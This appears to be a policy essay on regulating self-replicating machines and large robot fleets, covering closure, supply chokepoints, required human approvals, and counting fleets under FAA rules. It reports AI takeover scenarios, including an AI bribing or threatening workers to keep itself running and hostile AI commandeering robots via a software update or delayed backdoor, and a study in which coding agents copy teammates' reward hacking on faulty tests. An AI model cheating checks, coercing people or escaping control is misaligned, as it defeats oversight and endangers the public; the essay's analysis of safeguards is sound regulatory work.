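The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine self-replication in the late 1940s. The idea seems paradoxical, since a machine that held a complete plan of itself would apparently need a plan of the plan, and so on for ever. Von Neumann's solution, as Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe it, has four parts:

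- a constructor, A, that builds whatever a blueprint describes;
- a copier, B, that duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it;
- a controller, C, that switches the other two on in turn;
- a blueprint of all three, written f(A + B + C).

The controller first runs the copier, which produces a second blueprint. It then runs the constructor, which follows the original blueprint and builds a new A, B and C. Once the machine attaches the second blueprint to the new parts, there are two complete machines, each of the form

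(A + B + C) + f(A + B + C)

The copier duplicates the blueprint, so the blueprint doesn't have to describe itself. Biologists later found that cells also use DNA both as instructions and as something to copy. If the blueprint also describes another device, the machine makes one of those devices with every copy of itself. A self-copying factory could therefore produce useful goods or weapons as it grew.

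Von Neumann also sketched a physical version, a machine with an arm in a stockroom full of spare parts. It would pick up parts, test each one, throw back the wrong ones and join the right ones together. He died in 1957 without finishing the design, which might have needed millions of parts and had no energy supply. Freitas and Merkle point out that the machine doesn't have to make its own parts, because they are already in the stockroom. A robot factory has no such stockroom, so somebody has to make the motors and chips, and the equipment that makes them.

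### Closure

Closure measures how much of the work of copying itself a system can do. Freitas and Merkle imagine taking a factory apart and asking whether it could have made all of its own components. If it couldn't, it needs outside help to make a copy. They apply the same question to energy and to information, meaning the instructions that control production.

A 1980 NASA study, which Freitas co-edited, added that a factory must make enough of each part, fast enough. Suppose a factory can make every type of bearing it contains, but only ten a day, and a copy of the factory needs 50,000. The bearings alone would take nearly 14 years. The owner could add another bearing machine, but the factory may not be able to make that machine's parts.

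The NASA team designed a factory for the Moon along these lines. According to Freitas and Merkle, a 100-ton "seed" would land, dig up lunar soil, extract metals from it, and produce a copy of itself in a year. After ten years of doubling, the factory would be about a thousand times larger and generate roughly 2 gigawatts, as much as two big nuclear reactors. The team aimed to make everything on site, including computer chips, which would come from a 7-ton plant. However, the team assumed the one-year copying time, partly because earlier studies had used similar figures, so the design is better evidence of what a self-copying factory would need than of how fast one could grow.

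Less ambitious studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90–96% closure was attainable, meaning that a system could produce that share of what it needs to copy itself. Engineers call the missing 4–10% "vitamin parts" because humans also need vitamins from outside to reproduce. Chips come first on most lists because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment.

A percentage like this would make a poor legal threshold. A system with 99% closure by weight can't build a working robot without chips, while one with 60% closure might grow quickly if the other 40% were steel and plastic that anyone can buy. Regulators would learn more by asking which parts a system can't make and who sells them.

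The result also depends on what one counts as the system. Freitas and Merkle credit Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit with nearly complete closure a century ago, because it turned iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations into finished cars. But the complex had closure only for making cars and didn't build copies of itself. It also employed tens of thousands of people. Freitas and Merkle's definition allows this, since they call a system self-replicating if it produces all its own structure, whoever controls it. A law about machines that people might be unable to stop has to count human work as an outside input, because workers can stop working.

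### The broadcast design

Freitas and Merkle treat a missing input as a possible safety feature. They wrote mainly about microscopic machines that would assemble products from molecules, but the principle applies to machines of any size.

In the broadcast design, the building machines store no plans. A central computer sends them instructions one step at a time, and each machine follows the current step and then discards it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Merkle calling such builders "gutless wonders" that can barely interpret an order like "move your arm one nanometre to the left". They can build more of their own kind only while the instructions continue. Freitas and Merkle describe this as "inherently safe" because no builder can work alone.

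The same reasoning applies to materials. A designer can make every copy depend on an artificial ingredient that doesn't exist in nature and only the owner supplies. Freitas and Merkle write that safety in both cases comes from the ability to physically separate the machine from something vital. The rules of BattleBots, a televised robot-fighting competition, applied a simple version of this idea by requiring every robot to cut power to its wheels and weapons within one second of losing its control signal.

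Freitas and Merkle also helped draft the Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code from around 2000 for molecular manufacturing. They report that, under the code, artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The code also recommends audit trails, encrypted instructions, and termination dates built into the machines.

The broadcast design keeps builders under control by making them depend on a link to a transmitter, although a robot's connection is usually considered a risk. But whoever controls the transmitter controls every builder, so the design protects people from a runaway machine but not from a malicious owner or someone who steals the owner's codes.

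A rule that robots must get assembly instructions from outside also works only if the robots doing the building can't work out the steps themselves. If the maker of a humanoid with a capable on-board model stopped sending instructions, the robot might work out the next step from a manual or by examining a finished robot. The rule would therefore need a second rule to keep general models out of the robots that do the building, but manufacturers are moving toward using them. Withholding a necessary part, such as a chip, is a more reliable safeguard for such robots because they can't produce the part by reasoning alone.

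### How far robots build robots today

On 12 September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH started production at a humanoid robot factory in Liuzhou. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports a capacity of 10,000 robots a year from a site of 14,000 square metres, about the size of two football pitches. According to the company's announcement, as described in Kanchwala's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (2026), Siemens-built digital systems manage production, while robots assist with manufacturing, testing and storage. This is a more modest role than the plant's slogan, "robots making robots", suggests.

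The plant's figures look like those of an ordinary factory. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) confirms the rate of one robot every ten minutes. At that rate, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. Continuous operation would produce over 50,000 a year. The difference could be due to weak demand or to a human workforce that works only during the day. The plant's planned output per square foot is also slightly below the figure Denain and Rivière give for car factories.

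A second Chinese company, PrimeBOT, raised its daily assembly capacity from 10 robots to 240 in 37 days, according to Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026). It produced its 10,000th humanoid two weeks after its 5,000th. That is about 357 a day, more than the stated capacity, so the total may include robots from other lines. Denain and Rivière put worldwide humanoid production in 2025 at about 16,000, and PrimeBOT alone has now made well over half that number.

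People still do much of the work of making robots. A photograph in People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) shows staff testing humanoids at a new factory in Foshan. In the United States, Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at a factory that it hopes will make 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, plus about 40,000 workers to build the factories. They expect robots to speed up robot production eventually, but only after companies have deployed many capable ones.

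Robots help make other robots, and robot arms have done so for years. None of these factories comes close to making robots without outside parts or human labor. An assembly plant presumably buys its chips and batteries, and people install and repair the equipment.

### When a system might run without people

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone that amounts to complete closure. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain its power grid and buildings to keep running, and to grow it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power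 stations.

Ability alone wouldn't be enough, because an AI system that knew how to repair power lines might not get robots to them in time if people still did all the repairs. Cotra thinks the gap between ability and use would be short, because AI companies and chip manufacturers would race to automate. This part of the definition is useful to a regulator, who can count the robots in a power station much more easily than assess what a model could do there.

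Cotra wrote that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, debated that forecast later in 2026 in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee put the chance of such a population existing within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance of it never existing at 10–20%. His median estimate was 50 years.

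Much of the disagreement is about whether today's robots are limited more by their bodies or by their AI. Cotra suspects the AI. Companies already make thousands of humanoids, so better AI could make existing bodies useful quickly, as she thinks happened with self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from adequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. A human body can also work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't economical, however capable its AI is.

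Lee also expects the number of robots to grow slowly even after someone builds a good one. Six years before the debate, he tried Starship's pavement delivery robot, which worked well, and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no great technical breakthrough. Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a convincing humanoid prototype to the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable machines that could replace people.

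Another obstacle is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable, and that very capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

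Most usefully for the law, Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. This remaining work is scattered across the world. If a system needs metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will take over these odd jobs at about the same time, as language models did with many kinds of writing.

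The factory figures from 2026 slightly support Cotra's view, since Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. But Denain and Rivière think most buyers still want humanoids for research or marketing, so rising sales are weak evidence that the robots are useful. Breakdown rates would be better evidence, because Lee's case rests mainly on durability. Cotra's forecast requires many difficult things to go right within a decade, in mines as well as chip plants. But Lee's analogy with delivery robots assumes that AI does little to speed up the engineering, which is the point in dispute.

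They agree that a weaker milestone would come first. An AI system could run much of an economy by giving orders to people with cameras and earpieces, years before robots could replace them. Cotra guesses that AI systems now depend on tens of millions of people and wants researchers to track the number. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI system could potentially keep itself going by bribing or threatening them.

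In a related 2023 article for Understanding AI, *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, Lee argued that intelligence alone wouldn't give a hostile AI control of the world, which also takes workers, infrastructure and raw materials. For example, the physicist Leo Szilard understood in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible, but he couldn't build one by himself. That took tens of thousands of people and the US government, and the president decided how to use the bomb. A rogue AI would similarly start with no factories, and its robots would stop working when nobody repaired them. Lee concluded that people should keep control of the physical world and be cautious about handing it to autonomous machines.

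This is a good argument against the idea that an escaped program could conquer the world from a server, but it is weaker if a company deliberately gives its AI factories. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, described that possibility to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. A rich company with a superintelligent AI could buy car plants, convert them to make robots, and at first pay millions of people to do the work while the AI coached them through their phones. The company would not need to act in secret or offer workers any inducement beyond a wage. Kokotajlo adds that a robot economy could in principle double every few weeks, since grass can grow that fast. The comparison establishes only that such growth is physically possible, because nobody knows how to build a factory that works like grass.

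Control of factories is important in both Lee's argument and Kokotajlo's scenario. If a lack of physical resources restrains a dangerous AI system, offers to supply those resources should receive legal scrutiny.

### Scarce parts as points of control

Suppose a system starts with 1,000 robots and doubles their number every six months. Five years contain ten doublings, so it ends with

1,000 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024,000 robots.

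Now suppose that each new robot needs one controller, the computer that runs it, and that the system can't make controllers. If the world's suppliers sell it 20,000 a year, then after five years it has at most

1,000 + 5 × 20,000 = 101,000 robots.

One missing part has reduced the total by 90%, and growth is now a steady 20,000 a year instead of a doubling.

The limit takes time to have any effect. A system that bought its full allowance of controllers from the start and stored the surplus could keep doubling its robots for almost three years. If it couldn't store controllers, it would hit the limit after two years and finish with 76,000 robots. A legal cap should therefore cover stockpiles as well as annual purchases. It would also have to account for substitutes, because if one controller could run four robots, the ceiling would rise to about 400,000.

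Precision reducers are the parts in shortest supply for real humanoids. These are small gearboxes that let a fast, weak motor move a heavy limb, and a humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million a year of one important type, the planetary reducer. At six per humanoid, this is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if no other industry used any. By contrast, a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras made each year.

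Reducers would nevertheless be a poor long-term point of control. Making them requires micrometre precision but no clean room, and Chinese companies are already challenging the established Japanese suppliers. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. American limits on sales would also do little to restrict a robot factory that buys its reducers in Shenzhen.

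Chips are much harder for a robot factory to make, since a single chip plant costs billions of dollars. But a cap on purchases strict enough to restrain a robot factory would also interfere with many businesses that have nothing to do with robots. A humanoid can run on the same kind of small computer used on office desks, and a large employer might easily buy 20,000 of those in a year.

A duty to report would be more sensible than a cap. Sellers of reducers and robot controllers could tell a regulator about unusually large orders, especially from a buyer with no obvious customers for the robots. Reporting wouldn't stop anyone by itself, but compounding growth has to appear in some supplier's orders, and officials would have a year or two to ask questions.

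### RAND's ban on unattended hazardous production

Vermeer and colleagues suggest that governments could ban fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials from end to end, if the economic or social benefits can't justify the extreme risks.

The one-sentence proposal does not define its terms. Suppose an automated plant makes chlorine, robots fill the cylinders, and a driverless lorry takes them to a waterworks. Chlorine is poisonous, but it makes drinking water safe. Somebody would have to decide whether the benefit justifies the risk, so in practice the ban would work like a licence that an operator gets by making a case to an official.

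Its other weakness is the phrase "end to end". If one person drove the lorry, the operation would no longer be completely autonomous, even if the driver did not know what was in the cylinders. RAND's researchers warn that even law-abiding companies may follow the exact wording of a ban while avoiding its purpose, and that inspections would be hard to carry out on a large scale.

A better rule elsewhere in their report is to have people monitor the crucial points of each hazardous operation. For the chlorine plant, the crucial point is probably where the cylinders leave the site. In a few minutes, a person there could weigh some of them, compare the shipment with the order, and stop it if something looked wrong. Full automation had left nobody there to notice a problem.

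The person would need their own source of information and the authority to refuse. Someone who follows instructions from an earpiece adds nothing to safety, and Kokotajlo calls such a person a "moist robot". Verifying genuine human involvement is an enforcement problem, but a statute can at least specify what the person must be able to do.

### A required human step in copying

The same mechanism would suit systems that expand themselves. A law could let a factory make any number of robots but require a named person to approve each new production line that robots build or install. The equipment could be designed to stay off until it received that person's cryptographic key. This is a broadcast design with only one message, and the approval serves as an artificial vitamin, an input the system needs but cannot produce itself.

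The number of approvals needed would depend on how fast a factory expands and hardly at all on how much it produces. A plant making 240 robots a day would need none while its lines stayed the same, but a system doubling its lines every six months would soon need dozens, which would give the person signing them an obvious reason to question the expansion.

Freitas and Merkle would go further and ban the most dangerous self-copying machines, those that could forage for materials in the open, with lighter rules for safer kinds. They oppose a ban on the whole field because they think it would fail and would mainly slow down responsible groups that might develop defences. They quote the legal scholar Glenn Reynolds, who blames an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets for the later German missile strikes on London. The two events are nearly 70 years apart, so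 the example proves very little.

Their economic argument is better. A manufacturer can get most of the benefit of cheap automated production without letting any machine copy itself independently. A robot factory loses nothing today by buying its chips from a specialist, so a ban on complete self-copying would cost industry almost nothing. But if Cotra and Kokotajlo are right about the commercial and military pressure to automate every stage, such a ban could become very expensive to obey. Governments would probably find it easier to pass one before that happens.

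### The unstaffed factory and ordinary automation

Each meaning of access to manufacturing leads to a different answer for the unstaffed factory in the test cases, where fixed arms make robot joints.

| Meaning | Does the unstaffed factory qualify? | What would change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating a machine in a factory | Yes | Nothing short of closing it |
| Making hazardous goods | No, joints aren't hazardous | A switch to explosives or toxic chemicals |
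| Making robots | Only in part, since it makes components | Adding final assembly |
| Running a system that can copy itself | No | Making its own arms, machine tools and chips, and installing them unaided |

The US listing of foreign robots excludes this factory's fixed arms, and RAND's ban on hazardous production wouldn't apply either. But robot joints usually contain reducers, the part that now limits humanoid production, so the factory may make them. That would be a reason to have it report its output and large customers, but not much of a reason to restrict the arms.

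The definition of "unstaffed" also needs to specify a period. The factory may run overnight with nobody inside, but over a month people probably deliver steel and replace worn tools. In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring an industry's dependence on people by how far its output would fall if no human could do any of the work. She writes that in every major sector, the fall would always have been 100%. She calls the first point at which machines could produce anything unaided "adequacy". An inspector could use a factory's maintenance and delivery records to estimate how far its output would fall over 30 days without human labor.

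Manufacturers could object that any such test would cover ordinary automation, and they would be right about many versions of it. A rule against robots making robots would apply to plants that use robot arms to assemble vacuum cleaners. A rule based on the share of automated work would be worse. If Lee is right that companies will automate 95–99% of many jobs, a 95% threshold would cover many efficient, harmless factories, while a 100% threshold would cover nothing until a system no longer needed people.

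*Legislating the Future for Physical AI in Agile Manufacturing* (Liang and Li, 2026) proposes rules that set no threshold for the whole factory, so a factory could automate as much as it liked. The rules sort the actions and outputs of AI-run machines into three levels of risk and divide duties between the model's provider, the integrator, the plant's owner and its operator, according to what each controls. Safeguards include audit trails, a fixed range of safe behaviour, and plans for undoing a bad software change. The rules suit accidents and defective products well, but they don't directly address a plant that works perfectly and keeps expanding.

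A narrow test could cover that remaining case without affecting most automation. It would apply only when a system makes a substantial part of its own production equipment and can install that equipment without human approval. A car plant that buys its welding arms from another company would not qualify. Neither would UBTECH's robots, which assist on production lines but, according to the company, don't build new ones. The unstaffed factory would qualify only if it started replacing and adding to its own machines. Until then, its owner would only have to keep records that a well-run factory probably keeps anyway.

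## The number of robots pursuing a shared objective

A self-copying factory would be dangerous mainly because it could produce so many machines, but anyone with enough money can already buy a large fleet. A law could therefore limit the number of robots directly, regardless of their source. Counting seems to be the simplest test, since an inspector needs no force gauge or access to the software, but it is hard to decide which robots belong in the same count.

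### What to count

Robots can belong together in at least five ways.

- Common ownership means that one person or company has legal title to the machines. It is easy to look up but often uninformative, because a leasing firm may own 3,000 drones and direct none of them.
- Common control means that one person, company or program directs the machines. The operator of the drone fleet has it even if a bank owns every drone.
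- Common software means that the machines run the same program or AI model, whoever owns them.
- Communication means that the machines exchange messages, so what one detects or decides can affect another.
- A shared objective is a goal that several machines work towards, whether or not they communicate.

Robots with identical instructions do not necessarily share an objective. For example, 10,000 household robots may all have the instruction "keep the house tidy", but each has a different house. One way to tell whether robots share an objective is to ask whether the others would have less to do if one finished its work. Drones in a delivery fleet share an objective because each parcel one drone delivers leaves one fewer for the rest. The household robots do not, because sweeping a kitchen in Leeds does not reduce the work of a robot in Bristol.

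The size of the largest group depends on which link the law uses.

| Link | Drone fleet | Identical household robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common ownership | 150, if the operator owns them | 1 |
| Common control | 150 | 1, unless someone can send them all an update |
| Common software | 150, if they are all the same model | 10,000 |
| Communication | Anything from 1 to 150 | 1 |
| Shared objective | 150 | 1 |

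There are 67 times as many household robots as drones, but the drones are the larger group by most of these counts. A threshold of 100 machines under common control would cover the drones and miss the household robots, while a threshold of 1,000 machines with common software would do the opposite. Which machines a threshold covers therefore depends more on the link used to group them than on the number.

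The law also has to specify whether control means giving orders or being able to give them. The manufacturer of the household robots doesn't direct them, but it could begin directing them if it can change their software overnight.

### What many machines can do together

Numbers matter partly because several machines can do things that one can't. Four humanoids can carry a piano downstairs. The same applies to attacks. Suppose the guards at a fuel depot can bring down 10 drones a minute. If 150 drones arrive evenly over an hour, or 2.5 a minute, the guards stop them all. If all 150 arrive in the same minute, 140 get through, even though the drones are no heavier or more intelligent.

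This danger depends much more on whether the robots share a controller or an objective than on who owns them or what software they run. If 150 hobbyists each owned one of these drones, the drones would rarely converge on the same depot. Communication makes coordination easier, but even offline robots can start a task at the same time using their own clocks.

Vermeer and colleagues also worry about the number of robots compared with the number of people protecting the public. Their combined projections for self-driving vehicles, drones and mobile robots far exceed the US federal civilian and military workforce. This ratio would become important if one attacker could direct a large share of the machines at once. Without such coordination, it is less alarming. The United States already has hundreds of cars for every police officer, which is manageable because the drivers all want to go to different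 places.

### How many machines can fail together

Robots that never cooperate can still share a fault. Suppose each of the 10,000 household robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing a dangerous fault in any year. The average number of faulty robots per year is

10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1.

This average is the same whether the faults are independent, such as worn bearings, or shared, such as a bug in the software all the robots run, but the two kinds of fault are spread differently over time.

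If the faults are independent, about 37% of years have no faulty robot and another 37% have exactly one. Five or more robots would be faulty in the same year about once every 270 years. The chance that all 10,000 would fail in the same year is negligible, at 1 in 10^40,000.

If 10,000 robots each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of being faulty in a given year, an average of one robot will be faulty each year. If the fault is shared, the average is the same, but all 10,000 robots are faulty in one year out of 10,000 and none are faulty in the others. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An ambulance service can cope with one dangerous robot a year, but perhaps not with 10,000 on the same night.

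The figure of once in 10,000 years applies to a single product. If 1,000 different robot models were on sale, each with this level of risk, one of them would fail everywhere about once a decade. The assumed risk may also be too low, since software companies release faulty updates fairly often.

In July 2024, one such update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start up to receive the repair, so staff had to fix them by hand. Remote repair is therefore a weaker safeguard for robots if the fault also disables the update system.

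Running different programs on the robots reduces the number that fail together. If the 10,000 robots ran ten independently written programs, with 1,000 robots on each, program failures would be about ten times as frequent, but each would affect only a tenth of the robots. The average would still be one faulty robot a year. But ten programs are expensive to write and maintain, and different programmers often make the same mistakes.

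Staged updates are a cheaper precaution. The manufacturer sends the new software to 100 robots, waits a few days, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If the update makes one robot in 20 misbehave immediately, about five of the first 100 will do so. The method is much weaker against a backdoor set to activate on a later date, because the first 100 robots would seem to work normally until then.

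### The claim about one software update

A shared fault can also be deliberate. Vermeer and colleagues raise the possibility that "millions of proliferated robots are a software update away" from becoming bodies for hostile AI.

The CrowdStrike failure makes the "one update" part of the claim believable, because one faulty file reached more machines than most robot companies have ever sold. The incidents with household robots also show that one flaw can expose thousands of robots to strangers.

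The rest of the claim is about the future. Most of the millions of robots that companies now make each year are vacuums, which could spy on people but could hardly carry out an insurgency. Humanoids are still far fewer, and different companies make them. A hijacker would also need an AI model that could plan an attack in an unfamiliar building, running on the robots or remotely over a connection that nobody cut. These obstacles will probably shrink, and Vermeer and colleagues want governments to act while designs are still easy to change.

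The number of robots that accept updates signed with the same key may be more useful to monitor than total sales. It is the upper limit on how many robots a thief with that key could alter. A regulator could ask each manufacturer for this number, which the company probably already has.

### Bad behaviour that spreads between machines

Common-cause failures arise from something the machines already share. Machines that communicate can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. The best evidence for this so far comes from software agents without bodies.

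*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could report the faulty test or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code to pass it.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw a cheat in the record still copied it.

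Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the other agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for agents without one. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

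The most useful result for a law based on the number of machines may be that team size by itself hardly affected cheating. When agents had no earlier work to look at, none of the 155 in teams of seven cheated, and only two of the 159 in teams of 256 did. The factor that mattered was whether an agent saw another one cheat.

A warehouse robot might find that it can meet its delivery target by crossing a walkway reserved for people. If the scheduling program records the trip as a success and shares it with other robots, they may take the same route. Household robots that have no contact with each other couldn't learn this way.

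The study is weak evidence about robots. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The result also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the experiments give a good reason to test robots that communicate in groups, because agents that behaved well alone often behaved badly after seeing what their teammates did.

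### US limits on the number of drones

The FAA's existing rules for small drones forbid one person from piloting more than one drone at a time without a waiver. This restriction does not cap the total number of drones, so a company with 150 pilots could fly 150 at once. It is meant to ensure that someone can pay attention to each aircraft.

Operators have often asked to fly more drones at once. *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025), from NAAA, the trade association for crop-spraying pilots, lists seven petitions between 2020 and 2023 for "swarm" flights with up to five drones per pilot.

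The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025 (FAA, 2025), would limit the size of the fleet instead. It covers drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight, which now need individual waivers or exemptions. The proposal has two levels of approval. The FAA's fact sheet describes the lower one, a permit, as suitable for lower-risk operations with a limited fleet size, weight and scope.

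DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) lists the permit limits for each use. The population density categories run from Category 1, which includes remote areas, to Category 5, the centres of major cities.

| Use | Active drones allowed | Maximum weight of each | Highest population density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb | Category 3 |
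| Demonstrations | 50 | 110 lb | Category 2 |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 lb | Category 3 |
| Civic interest, under a government contract | 25 | 110 lb | Category 3 |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 lb | Category 1 |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 lb | Category 1 |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 lb | Category 3 |
| Flight testing | No limit | 1,320 lb | Category 1 |

Law firms disagree about agriculture, where Pillsbury gives a limit of 25. The difference would matter to a contractor with 15 crop sprayers.

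An operator that exceeds the limit for delivery, agriculture, surveying or civic work needs a certificate. According to DLA Piper, it must set up a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. It also needs a training programme that the FAA accepts, has to pass validation tests, and gets closer supervision. The FAA would not issue certificates for the other four uses, so operators could not exceed those limits.

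The fleet of 150 delivery drones in the test cases would need a certificate. This seems a reasonable result for a crude proxy, because the company can keep flying its drones if it shows that it manages the extra risk.

The FAA evidently didn't treat the number of drones as a measure of danger by itself. A full delivery fleet under a permit could weigh 5,500 pounds, while ten crop sprayers could weigh 13,200 pounds. The sprayers can be heavier because they may fly only over areas with hardly any people. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* likewise lists fleet size, along with the drones' size, weight and speed, among the reasons an operator might need a certificate.

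None of these fleet limits is in force, and they could still change. DLA Piper calculated that an executive order required a final rule by 2 April 2026. The FAA received more than a million comments and later reopened the comment period to seek more views on right of way and on devices that let aircraft detect each other electronically, according to its *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. The rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, with a deadline later that month (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

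### The US cap on exempted vehicles

In the US, a manufacturer can apply for a temporary exemption to sell vehicles that don't meet every federal safety standard, for example because they have no steering wheel or mirrors. In 2025, the usual exemptions still allowed each manufacturer at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. The robotics company Nuro received one in 2020 for up to 5,000 small delivery vehicles over two years.

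The cap limits how many people an unproven design can endanger before anyone knows how well it works. Because it applies even if every vehicle has a different owner, a similar rule could cover identical household robots, which a limit on each operator's fleet would miss.

A yearly limit doesn't cap the total, so a manufacturer that kept renewing its exemption could have 10,000 vehicles on the road after four years, all with the same fault. The cap also delays good designs. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the cap in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year, but it never became law. A limit that rose automatically as a design built up a good safety record would reduce the delay without exposing everyone to a faulty design at once.

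### Large fleets that do little harm

Some very large fleets pose little danger. A drone light show may use 1,000 aircraft under one program to draw a single picture in the sky. The drones have common control, communication and a shared objective, so the show would exceed almost any limit based on the number of robots. But the drones are usually small, and the organisers can keep the audience away from the area below them.

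Amazon announced in 2025 that it had installed its millionth warehouse robot and was introducing an AI model to coordinate the fleet's movements. Most of these robots stay inside buildings, often in areas closed to people. A bad update might delay many parcels, but it couldn't make the robots leave the buildings.

NBAA (2025), the US trade association for business aviation, made a similar complaint about Part 108, telling the FAA that sorting operators by fleet size "seems random". It gave the example of a company that uses 30 drones to inspect towers on hundreds of acres of its own land. The company would need a certificate because surveying permits cover at most 25 drones, even though its drones would rarely fly over anybody else.

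The example is good, but it mainly shows that location matters. If the same 30 drones inspected towers in a suburb, a shared fault could drop them all on houses and roads, and the number would matter again. NBAA wants the FAA to judge an operation by its complexity instead, which would be a more accurate test but much harder to measure. Elsewhere in the same letter, it asks for paperwork duties that reflect an operator's "size and complexity", so it still considers size relevant.

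Autonomy Global's *Grounded or Cleared for Takeoff?* reports that experts also questioned the 100-drone limit, and that small companies worried about the jump from a permit to a certificate. Any exact threshold is arbitrary at the margin, since the 101st drone is no more dangerous than the 100th. But one extra drone can bring a new set of duties, so a company might turn down work to stay at 100. Adding the duties gradually, for instance at 50, 100 and 200 drones, would make each step smaller but the rule more complicated.

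Existing operators could also lose freedom. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* notes that public safety agencies can already get nationwide waivers with no fleet limit. A fire department with 40 drones might reasonably question whether the new threshold would make anyone safer.

Counting robots also depends on good records. NBAA says some operators register thousands of drones at once, and objects to giving each one an individual aircraft number. One of the light-show petitions on NAAA's list sought a single registration for many drones. A single registration would save paperwork, but officials could no longer use the register to determine a fleet's size. NBAA instead proposes using the serial number each drone already broadcasts, which would avoid that problem.

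### Splitting a fleet

The owner of the 150 delivery drones could try to avoid the certificate by setting up two companies with 75 drones each. Both would be under the limit, although the same dispatch program might still direct every flight. If the rule counted drones by the company named on the permit, this would work, and the owner would benefit from making the fleet harder to supervise.

Counting drones by who controls them works better. An inspector would ask which computer sends the drones their orders and who can change its instructions. If both companies use the same dispatch server, the law would treat their drones as one fleet of 150. The owner could avoid this by giving each company its own server, keys and staff, but a hacker who broke into one company could then command only 75 drones. Evading the test would therefore make the fleet somewhat safer, which is one sign that the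 test is good, although the law would still have to deal with the companies' common software.

US banking law has dealt with a similar trick for decades. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they treat all the transactions they know one person made on the same day as a single transaction. Breaking up a deposit to avoid the report is a crime, even if the money was obtained legally. A robot law could make it an offence to divide a fleet to avoid a threshold. Prosecutors would have to prove that purpose, so the offence would work best as a backup to the rule about control.

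Control can also become concentrated without anyone trying to evade the law. Suppose 40 small delivery companies fly 50 drones each and all buy their routes from the same supplier. No company exceeds 100 drones, but a fault at the supplier could misdirect all 2,000. The FAA's proposal covers outside services such as drone traffic management, so regulators seem to recognize that others may share control with the operator.

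### Objectives that nobody can observe

A shared objective may be the best description of a dangerous group of robots, but it is the hardest of the five links to verify. An inspector can find a dispatch server or compare two copies of a program, while an objective may exist only in an owner's intentions or in the billions of numbers that make up a trained model.

Robots' behaviour can be misleading about whether they share an objective. When a concert ends, 150 robotaxis may converge on the stadium because each is looking for a passenger, and they might look coordinated even if they came from competing companies. But 10,000 robots with a secret order to act at midnight on Friday would look unrelated until then.

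Investors can try to hide a shared aim in a similar way, by each holding a small stake. Under US securities law, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares generally has to disclose it. Investors who act together count as one, so five allies with 2% each generally have to disclose their holdings too. Courts can infer an agreement from messages, meetings and the timing of trades.

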